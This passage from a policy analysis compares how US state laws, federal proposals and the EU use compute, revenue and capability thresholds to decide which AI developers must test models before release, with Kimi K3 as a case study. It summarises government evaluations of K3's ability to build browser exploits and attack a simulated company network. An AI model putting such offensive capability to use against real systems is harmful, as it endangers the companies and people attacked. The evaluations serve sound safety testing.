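| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | 3 × 10^24 | 3% |
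| EleutherAI | Filtered 6.9B models | 2.3 × 10^22 | 0.02% |

The Qwen3 figure assumes 22 billion active parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. The state laws also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, so some totals should be higher. Even so, Llama 3.1 would have needed more than twice its original training compute to exceed the threshold. Newer models may have crossed it, but developers often don't disclose enough for outsiders to tell.

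**Google** is very likely a large frontier developer. Its revenue is far above $500 million, and training a Gemini model above the threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have taken only 2.6 times the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024. But the pre-release duties apply only to frontier models, and Google's open Gemma models are much too small to qualify. A 31-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 540 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, 12 times as many as Inkling did. Google therefore has no pre-release duties for Gemma under these laws, and neither do the Swiss universities for Apertus.

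**Meta** is in a similar position if its closed model Muse Spark exceeded the threshold, which seems likely given what Meta spent on training two years earlier. The 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, which Meta distilled from Muse Spark, is too small to count. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. The final version dropped that clause, which benefits large developers like Meta. Muse Spark Open, the larger open model, could be covered in its own right if its training took enough compute. Meta would then have to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases the weights.

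**Alibaba** easily passes the revenue test, but Qwen3 was at only 5% of the compute threshold, so a later model would need about 20 times as much compute to be in scope. New York's law can apply to foreign developers because it covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state. It is unclear whether New York could collect a fine from a Chinese company that ignored the law.

A funded startup such as Thinking Machines would need about nine times Inkling's training compute to become a frontier developer. If it got there with less than $500 million in revenue, it would have to report serious incidents, produce the short report, and let staff who work on catastrophic risk raise concerns under California's and Illinois's whistleblower rules. These duties might take a few days of a lawyer's time. SB 1047 would have required the same startup to run tests, put safeguards in place and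 get a yearly audit.

**A university** would have to use well over $100 million of computing to be in scope. New York's academic exemption would not cover the Swiss universities or an American university in another state, but they don't need it. If a large research university did train such a model, its total income could also put it over the revenue threshold.

The EU sets a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, above which adversarial testing is mandatory. Llama 3.1 405B and Inkling are both above it, but below the threshold at which an American state would require even the short report.

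### What the revenue exemption does

The compute threshold in these laws already exempts the smallest developers, so the revenue test helps only those that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and have less than $500 million in revenue. At current prices, such a company has used more than $100 million worth of computing on one model. It could probably afford a $1 million evaluation, though it might struggle to find the specialists or wait for the results.

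That makes the exemption hard to justify on grounds of cost alone. Revenue is also a poor guide to what a developer can train, because a startup can raise billions of dollars from investors before it has much revenue, especially if it gives its weights away. Z.AI makes some of the strongest open-weight models, yet on its 2025 revenue it would owe only the short report even if it trained a model far above the compute threshold.

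California's legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that they intended to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that those companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them. Compute and revenue thresholds make this easy for a small lab, which can confirm with one multiplication that it is out of scope.

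Because a developer must meet both tests, a bank or a retailer won't become a large frontier developer just by experimenting with AI. But the obligations still rise sharply at $500 million in revenue, where a developer must have a framework, risk summaries and, in Illinois, an audit. A company just below that line has some reason to stay there, though the extra work is small compared with the revenue it would have to give up.

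### The cost of taking part in lawmaking

The main duties in all these laws don't apply to small developers, partly because people argued for thresholds and exemptions, and that work costs money too. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that open-source developers can get workable changes to a bill, but only if they have the technical and legal expertise to take part in the legislative process.

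Slater's example is a 2025 California law that requires operating systems to collect users' ages and pass an age range to apps. The legislature evidently had Apple and Microsoft in mind. But small teams and volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, the free operating system, and some of those versions have no user accounts. Open-source groups explained this to legislators, who revised the law to exclude systems that people may freely copy, modify and redistribute. Without those groups, a volunteer project might have had to redesign its software or stop serving Californians.

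A similar problem came up with California's AI Transparency Act. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the startup Black Forest Labs asked for changes to license-revocation rules that conflict with open-source licenses, which are meant to be permanent. Such a clause can affect developers of any size, and checking a compute threshold would not reveal it.

The cost of tracking a bill is mostly fixed, whatever the developer's size. If a lawyer spent 100 hours on it at $500 an hour, that would cost $50,000, as much as the lab in the earlier examples spends on fine-tuning. Google would pay the same for the same hours and could use its existing staff. Three states now have similar laws, each with its own amendments.

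Large developers are better placed than small ones to keep up when bills change quickly. Legislators amended SB 53 on September 5, 2025, and the committee heard it again six days later. The committee noted in its September analysis that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. WTTW News reported that Illinois legislators amended SB 315 after recommendations and requests from Anthropic, the state emergency agency, Senate Republicans and the advocacy group Secure AI.

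That isn't evidence of regulatory capture, since Anthropic is among the companies likely to bear the law's heaviest duties, and the amendments did not extend those duties to small developers. Small labs can also share the cost of lobbying, as EleutherAI did by joining Mozilla's letter on SB 1047, and a threshold that one group wins protects every lab below it. But a group such as Mozilla has to choose which bills to work on, and a university lab has little say in that choice.

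## The 2026 American dispute over testing open-weight models

No US federal law requires developers to test an AI model before releasing it. In 2026 the White House set up a voluntary review, Anthropic and OpenAI proposed mandatory rules, and critics warned that the largest companies could use safety rules to hold back open-weight competitors. Most of that debate was about closed companies versus open ones, but the proposals would also treat a large open developer differently from a small one, usually favoring the small one.

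### From the June order to the December deadlines

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to design a voluntary program for reviewing the most advanced models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets companies give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they show it to other trusted partners. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier version allowed 90 days. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order does not authorize officials to require a license or advance approval for a release.

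Officials can still hold up a model in other ways, such as export controls. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that in June the government used them to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on security before letting the models return.

The dispute turned to open weights in July, after the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and officials threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that copied American models. On July 22, nearly 200 startups in the Little Tech Association urged the administration not to ban Chinese open-weight models. They argued that a ban would raise small companies' costs and entrench a few American providers, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*.

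Two days later, 25 companies and groups published the open letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, and smaller developers such as Arcee AI, Reflection and Mistral. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that the three biggest absentees, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, led the market for closed models and would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed that weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by August 2. Anthropic was still missing. Microsoft's August copy of the letter lists no universities.

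The signatories asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also wanted it to give startups and researchers more computing power and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. They endorsed rigorous evaluation but took no position on whether a law should require it before release, or whom such a law should exempt.

Axios reported that Trump's adviser David Sacks and other critics were already warning of regulatory capture. When Anthropic refused to sign the letter, Sacks and others accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

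Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a post for Anthropic on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He conceded that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said that this had never been his goal. He also argued that such a ban wouldn't prevent attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

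Amodei asked instead for tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He thought testing should settle whether open models are riskier, but he rejected the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defenses take years to build.

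On August 4, officials showed AI companies the review framework that the June order had called for. It defined a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This definition excluded American open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exclusion, citing three people familiar with the policy. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that the review was most likely to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and might not apply to Meta or SpaceX at all.

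The exemption may not have lasted. At the same meeting, officials said they were considering adding open models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published the framework as of September 10, and it is unclear whether the change took effect.

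The next step was an agreement with large companies only. On September 29, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should have four layers of oversight for frontier models: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

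On December 3, the White House announced the accord's first deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

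As of early December 2026, a developer of any size can publish a model's weights without a federal test or permit. Only six companies, all very large, have new federal commitments, which they took on voluntarily.

### How the three designs work

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed the Advanced AI Framework, which would apply only to developers that develop models taking more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of California's.

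Developers in scope would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a safety framework, a system card (a longer kind of model card) for each significantly more capable model, and a report on their overall risks every six months. They would engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted reports and publish a review of them. Penalties would rise with global revenue, unlike California's, which are capped at $1 million.

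Anthropic is less definite about how to stop a dangerous release. It lists possible powers for a government agency, including fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixes a violation and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. The agency might have to go to court to use these powers. Limits on existing models would do little once their weights were public.

Under one trigger in Anthropic's framework, a developer would need a new system card when it released a model with materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier one. This would affect large open developers in particular. If Meta published the weights of a model it had previously offered only online, the open version would probably need a new card, since anyone could remove its safeguards. Meta would then have to explain how publishing the weights changed the risk.

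OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes requiring developers to submit their most capable models to CAISI, the government's AI testing body, for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and say how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

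OpenAI would also require yearly outside audits of "large frontier developers", a term from the state laws. It wants Congress to adopt the main duties from those laws nationally, then override state rules on the same risks. Anthropic opposes overriding state law unless the federal rules are at least as strong as its own proposal.

OpenAI does not say how capable a model has to be before CAISI must test it. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that the missing threshold and who pays will determine whether OpenAI's plan protects new companies or entrenches existing ones. Khan also notes that incident reporting works poorly for open-weight models because developers can't see what happens to copies that other people run.

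| | Anthropic | OpenAI | White House, August version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | More than 10^25 FLOP, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | The "most capable" models, with no threshold given | Closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability |
| Legal force | Mandatory | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Who tests | The developer, with an independent evaluator | CAISI | Federal agencies |
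| Wait before release | None specified | A legal deadline, with no length given | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access |
| Power to block a release | Several options | None | None |
| Open-weight models | Same rules as closed models | No separate rules | Exempt |

### Meta, Nvidia, a startup and a university

Anthropic's framework would clearly cover Meta. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Meta spends far more than $1 billion a year on AI research. But the framework wouldn't necessarily require testing for every Meta model. Anthropic says it has in mind models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, so a small one like Muse Glimmer might not need a system card.

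Nvidia passes the compute test too. It trained its open-weight Nemotron-4 340B, released in 2024, on 9 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If revenue "derived" from AI includes chip sales, Nvidia exceeds $500 million many times over. If it includes only model revenue, Nvidia's status would depend on how much of its research budget counts as AI research. A law would have to define both terms, which Anthropic's framework doesn't do.

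Thinking Machines is an example of how the rules apply to a funded startup. Inkling's 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP puts it just above Anthropic's compute threshold, but the company has no duties under Anthropic's framework unless it also spends $1 billion a year in total or earns $500 million from AI. At the prices used above, Inkling's training run would have cost about $15 million, so the company could do more than 60 such runs a year before spending $1 billion on computing, though salaries and experiments would also count toward the limit.

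The larger Apertus model, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is below the compute threshold. If the Swiss universities trained a model above the threshold, they would almost certainly remain exempt because their AI revenue and spending are low. The lab that spends $50,000 on fine-tuning would be even further from the limits.

| Developer | Anthropic | OpenAI | White House, August version | White House, with the reported change |
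|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | In scope | Probably, for its strongest models | Open models exempt | Open models in scope at frontier capability |
| Nvidia | Very likely in scope | Depends on the model | Open models exempt | Open models in scope at frontier capability |
| Thinking Machines | Exempt below the money limits | Depends on the model | Open models exempt | Open models in scope at frontier capability |
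| Swiss universities | Exempt | Very unlikely | Outside the program | Very unlikely |

The financial tests in Anthropic's framework improve on the state laws' revenue threshold because they count only AI revenue and spending. They would exempt a large university with a small AI program but cover a startup that spends heavily before it has much revenue. OpenAI's plan and the reported White House change would cover developers based on model capability alone, so a startup with a strong enough model would be treated the same as Meta.

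### The gap in Anthropic's position

Anthropic's June framework exempts any developer below its revenue and spending limits, no matter how capable its model is. In his July post, Amodei wanted mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, including those from developers the framework exempts.

Suppose a startup earns $100 million a year and spends $300 million on AI research. It trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $28 million, and the model is as good at hacking as Anthropic's own. The startup would have to test the model under Amodei's July position but would have no duties under the June framework.

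Amodei's post gives startups and academia as examples of developers with less capable models, which partly obscures the difference between a developer's size and its models' capability. Startups and academic groups usually do have less capable models, especially academic groups, but Z.AI and Moonshot, both far smaller than Meta, have made some of the strongest open-weight models.

Anthropic seems to have anticipated the problem. The June framework bases its limits on how much training a dangerous model is currently thought to need, and suggests adding a capability threshold if that amount falls. It would also have an agency review the criteria at least yearly. The two positions could therefore be a first step and a long-term goal, although Amodei's post doesn't present them that way.

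Amodei's argument about distillation weakens the case for waiting, however. He says that distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch and lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chips would ordinarily allow. If he is right, a developer could already produce a dangerous model while staying under the June compute threshold.

Closing the gap would bring back the fixed-cost problem for a few small developers. The $1 million evaluation estimated earlier would equal nearly 4% of the cost of the startup's $28 million training run. If the startup had distilled a similar model for $5 million, the same evaluation would equal 20% of that cost.

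A law could instead require tests for every dangerous model and have the government pay when the developer is below Anthropic's revenue and spending limits. OpenAI's plan already assigns the testing to CAISI. Khan reports that a draft bill in the House of Representatives implies funding for CAISI of about $100 million a year. If CAISI spent half of that on evaluations costing $1 million each, it could test 50 models a year, which would be plenty for the roughly five frontier labs Khan counts and some startups. But Khan expects the shortage of experts to limit testing more than computing does, so the money might not buy that many tests.

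### Weighing the capture charge

Anthropic's framework exempts small open developers, so the charge of regulatory capture is weak if it means that the framework would burden them directly. The developers it would cover can afford it. Even if all the duties cost $20 million a year, a deliberately high guess, that would be 2% of a $1 billion research budget or 4% of $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's open-weight competitors that would have to pay are companies like Meta, Google and Nvidia.

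Anthropic could still gain from the framework. If testing or the threat of a ban led Meta to keep its strongest models closed, Anthropic would face less competition from free models. Startups and universities would lose models to build on, as critics of SB 1047 feared. The Little Tech Association's letter is good evidence that startups care about this kind of loss, though its members were defending their access to other companies' models, not their ability to release their own.

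In its August framework, the White House asked closed companies to submit their best models but asked nothing of American open developers, including Nvidia. If closed companies were trying to capture federal policy, they had not succeeded by then.

Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) supports the exemption but warns that a rich frontier lab can comply with Anthropic's proposed policies more easily than a small open-source team can. Arguments about Anthropic's motives are harder to settle. The company has asked for duties that it would have to meet itself. In Massachusetts, according to Axios, it backed a version of a bill that required independent testing every six months, while OpenAI endorsed one that did not. Sincere concern about safety could explain Anthropic's position, but so could an expectation that its rivals would find the tests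 harder.

OpenAI's proposal is more open to the charge that it would favor large developers. OpenAI says it wants to avoid unnecessary barriers for startups, but its plan sets no threshold, so nobody can check whether it would avoid them. Khan writes that the audits and evaluations would work as a "tollbooth" for startups trying to enter the frontier tier. A cost of $1 million would not stop a startup that had raised $2 billion, but it could matter to one that had reached the frontier cheaply.

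Large companies could also gain influence over testing after a law passed. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop some of its testing methods with frontier developers, who have much of the expertise. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous. Google can assign several researchers to help develop the methods, while a startup may have none to spare. If the tests suited Google's models and software, a small open developer might have to do extra work to run them. Khan's remedies include publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final decisions to CAISI.

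The secrecy of the White House framework creates a similar advantage. Forlini reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies attended the August 4 meeting, so access to the rules didn't depend on size alone. But developers who weren't at the meeting can't read them. If the White House adds open models to the framework, a startup near the frontier may have to ask officials whether its model is covered, because the tests that set the threshold are classified.

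### Open releases in return for antitrust relief

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, has proposed relief from antitrust law for developers that release open models on a schedule. This would reward open releases, whereas mandatory testing makes them more expensive.

Antitrust relief would mainly reward large companies. Google and Meta have fought major antitrust cases, so relief could be worth billions of dollars to them. It would be worth almost nothing to a university and little to most startups. Small developers would instead benefit from being able to plan around a steady supply of strong models to fine-tune. But they could lose if the relief let large companies buy competitors or coordinate with each other more freely.

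A schedule could also leave time for public testing if companies offered each model online before publishing its weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. They could earn money from the model in the meantime. A startup could do the same, but it would need enough chips to serve customers, which publishing the weights alone does not require.

### What a review would cost a startup in time

Exemptions and public funding can remove the cost of testing, but a startup covered by the rules would still have to wait for the review. A startup with 50 employees who cost $400,000 a year each spends about $1.6 million on them every 30 days. The loss from a 30-day delay would be smaller than that, because the staff could work on the next model during the review.

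Losing a lead could do more harm. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and it led open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index that month, according to ComplexDiscovery. Thirty days later, Moonshot launched the stronger Kimi K3. If a 30-day review had delayed GLM-5.2, it would have come out on the same day as Kimi K3. A large company can lose a lead and try again, but a startup may need the attention a lead brings to raise its next round of funding.

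An American review would not delay every developer. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that the White House built its program around voluntary cooperation, not labs in adversarial countries. An American startup that waited could therefore fall behind a Chinese one that didn't. Meta would face the same competition, but it would have more money to survive it.

Larger companies have had to wait too. Ramkumar reports that OpenAI delayed its latest models while the administration finished the framework, and that industry executives consider it risky to skip the voluntary review in case someone later finds a safety problem. A startup might feel that pressure more than Google would, since a startup has fewer lawyers and less influence in Washington if officials object.

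OpenAI's deadline would protect startups from an open-ended delay. Without a deadline, an overloaded CAISI might test Google's model first and leave a less prominent company waiting. But with one, a dangerous model could be released untested just when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests that Congress could give CAISI a limited extension instead of letting the developer release the model automatically. That would be safer, but the developer would wait longer because CAISI lacked staff.

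OpenAI's plan would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognized safety evaluation. A startup exempt from mandatory testing would still need an evaluation to sell its model to those agencies. Larger companies that already work with CAISI would have a head start, unless CAISI also accepted evaluations that startups could get more quickly from other testers.

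## Kimi K3 and powerful models from mid-sized companies

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company founded in 2023, is far below the American states' thresholds for both revenue and training compute. Yet when it published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model was better at hacking than the previous open-weight leader. Defenders of thresholds assume that models from developers below the thresholds are too weak to be dangerous, and K3 is a good test of that assumption.

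### The model and the company

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them on each token, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the weights fill 1.56 terabytes. Just holding them in memory takes about 20 H100 chips, so an attacker or an outside tester would need three eight-chip servers, which would cost about $1,150 a day at the $2 per chip-hour assumed above.

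Moonshot AI wrote its own license for K3. In its announcement of the weights, *Kimi K3开放日*, the company allows free use for internal research and in products for end users, and refers readers to the license for anything else. The license for its 2025 model, K2, was more permissive than most custom licenses. It only required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name.

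In Moonshot's own benchmark results, K3 came close to the best closed models of the time. It scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 43.5 without tools, against 53.3 for Fable 5 and 44.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, says K3 trails both models overall.

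K3 was further behind in hacking, which matters more for a pre-release duty. UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and asked it to turn them into working attacks. It scored 32%, against 24% for Z.AI's GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader. But K3 never got as far as running an attacker's own code, which the best models did on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The institutes also tested K3 on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3's safeguards did not prevent these attempts, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone gave it a way into the network. The simulation had no defenders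 and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack.

Moonshot is small by some measures and large by others. Its K2 paper has 199 authors, a rough indication of the size of its technical staff in 2025. Its annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March 2026 and $300 million in mid-June, according to *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, a report by the Chinese business outlet LatePost. *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the same June figure.

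Moonshot AI has raised far more from investors than it has earned from customers. It raised over $2 billion in May 2026, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026), which lists Alibaba and Tencent among its backers. LatePost puts the company's valuation at $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 and $35 billion after K3's launch. *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion* (Kitson, 2026) puts it at $31.5 billion in the summer and about $50 billion by October.

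### Which thresholds K3 crosses

Moonshot's model card and launch post don't give the token count needed to estimate K3's training compute, but the company's earlier models suggest a range. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports 15.5 trillion training tokens for K2. Moonshot then trained K2 on about 15 trillion more to make K2.5, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026).

If K3 was trained on as many tokens as K2, its training took 6 × 104 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. If it was trained on the combined 30.5 trillion tokens, it took 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly double the threshold. The higher figure is more plausible, because developers usually train a much larger model on more data than the last one, and the formula leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning. Renting the chips for 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $26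 million. To reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, K3 would have needed 160 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as Inkling.

The same arithmetic works for other developers. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter commentary by genaiassembling, lists 49 billion active parameters for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Mistral Large 3 has 41 billion, and so does Inkling, from the American startup Thinking Machines.

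| Developer | Model | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million in revenue in 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 16 trillion | 160 trillion | Almost certainly not |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 34 trillion | 340 trillion | No |
| Mistral | Large 3 | 41 trillion | 407 trillion | Probably not |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling | 41 trillion (it used 45 trillion) | 407 trillion | Almost certainly not |

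All four models are therefore near or above the EU's threshold, and almost certainly far below the state laws' threshold. California wouldn't require even the short report from any of these companies for these models.

Even if K3 fell just below 10^25 FLOP, Moonshot might not get the EU's open-source exemption. K3's license sets conditions on some uses, and China Money Network reports that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a share of revenue from hosting its models. The Commission could also put K3 in the EU's upper tier by classifying it as posing systemic risk, which it can do for models below the threshold.

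DeepSeek shows that revenue can be a poor guide to a developer's capabilities and value. LatePost, citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek took in about 475 million yuan (roughly $70 million) in the first seven months of 2026, around ten times its revenue for all of 2025. After earning about $7 million in 2025, it released one of the strongest open-weight models, and investors value it at around $74 billion.

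Revenue thresholds also lag behind fast growth, because California uses revenue from the previous calendar year. Z.AI's revenue was $105 million in 2025, but by August 2026 its sales were running at $1.6 billion a year, according to LatePost, which cautions that Z.AI hasn't said exactly how it calculates the figure. Even if a Z.AI model had crossed the compute threshold that month, California would have treated the company as small until January.

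### Why the same capability keeps getting cheaper

A compute threshold is based on how much computation went into training, but developers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same amount. Moonshot says K3's design and training methods made it about 2.5 times as compute-efficient as K2. The company presents this as a necessity because it had little computing power to spare.

Part of the saving comes from how K3 handles long texts. A standard language model compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the text quadruples that part of the work. According to genaiassembling, K3 replaces three-quarters of the layers that make these comparisons with layers that keep a running summary of fixed size, so their work only doubles. K3 also divides much of the network into 896 "experts" and sends each token to only 16 of them.

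Moonshot AI says that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on the chips. The company has published several of its tools, so other developers can get some of the same savings for free.

K2 came out in July 2025 and K3 a year later. If efficiency kept improving by a factor of 2.5 a year, a capability that takes C FLOP today would take C / 2.5^t after t years. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP now would need 4 × 10^25 in a year and about 10^25 in two and a half years. By then, California's threshold would miss models that are as capable as the ones its legislators had in mind but take a tenth of the compute to train. This extrapolates from one company's claim about one pair of models, and gains in general efficiency may not carry over to hacking or biology.

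Lowering the threshold would only partly fix this, because training compute is a poor way to compare the capabilities of old and new models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, probably more than K3, but is far weaker than K3. A threshold low enough to cover K3 would therefore probably also cover a new model that used as much compute as Llama and was no better.

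Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, can lower the cost further. A developer collects the stronger model's worked answers to many thousands of problems and trains its own model to reproduce them, so the new model needs much less trial and error. Buying the answers can be cheap. UK AISI paid about $15 per task when it tested one of Anthropic's models on hacking problems, and at that price 10,000 worked solutions would cost $150,000. The compute that went into the stronger model doesn't count toward the new model's total.

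Developers often distill their own models, as Meta did for Muse Glimmer. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. Amodei complained about Chinese developers doing this, and the United States threatened sanctions over it after K3's launch. China Money Network reported that officials were scrutinizing Moonshot in particular over alleged technology infringement.

In its published account, Moonshot credits its own architecture, data and training methods. Its technical report describes distillation, but from nine specialized models the company built itself, according to genaiassembling. Both accounts could be true, since a company could invent a better architecture and also train on a rival's answers. The dispute matters less for thresholds than for trade policy and Anthropic's business, because a rule based on training compute would not cover the model either way.

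### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. For most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases the estimate on the number of months between each open model's release and that of the earlier closed model it matches.

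AISI used 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years of security experience. On these, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it comes from fewer tests. An agent can also stall on the network because it plans badly over long periods, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

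The real gap could be shorter or longer than the study found. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the gap may be slightly shorter. But in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI declined to predict whether open models would follow as quickly. Three months after those jumps, K3 was still well behind the best American models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data showing a gap of four to eight months in general ability.

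Both open models used in the July estimate came from companies that earned far less than $500 million in 2025. A legislator who exempts companies of that size should therefore expect that, within about half a year, an exempt developer will release an open model with hacking skills that only the richest closed labs' models have today. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous those skills are and how much defenders can do in the meantime.

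### Four kinds of threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts thresholds by what they measure: the developer, the cost of the model, the model itself, or its effects in the world. It describes the last two as promising for safety rules but harder to put into practice, for reasons K3 illustrates.

| What the rule measures | Example | Kimi K3, before the weights came out | A weak model from a university |
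|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Revenue above $500 million | Missed | Exempt, unless the whole university's income counts |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Probably covered at 10^25 FLOP, missed at 10^26 | Usually exempt |
| The model | Scores on hacking or biology tests | Depends on the score required | Exempt, once somebody has tested it |
| The impact | Number of users | Possibly covered | Exempt |

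A model's impact is usually known too late to trigger a pre-release duty, because nobody can use a model before it is available and its developer can't count the people who run downloaded copies. K3 was unusual because it was an online service for 11 days before its weights were released. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that K3 was so popular that Moonshot ran out of computing power and stopped taking new subscriptions within days. A rule based on user numbers could have applied to K3 during those 11 days, though that is very little time for testing.

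Legislators therefore face a tradeoff. Revenue and compute thresholds reliably protect small developers and cost almost nothing to check, but they can exempt a dangerous model. A capability threshold covers a dangerous model whoever made it, but even a developer with little money must then pay for the full evaluation.

Which developers a law covers depends on how its thresholds combine as well as where they are set. In California, the heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both a compute limit and a revenue limit, so a developer below either one is exempt. A law that covered any model above either a compute limit or a capability limit could apply to K3 even if its developer had no revenue. But every developer below the compute limit would then need a way to show that its model was also below the capability limit.

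### The cost of finding out

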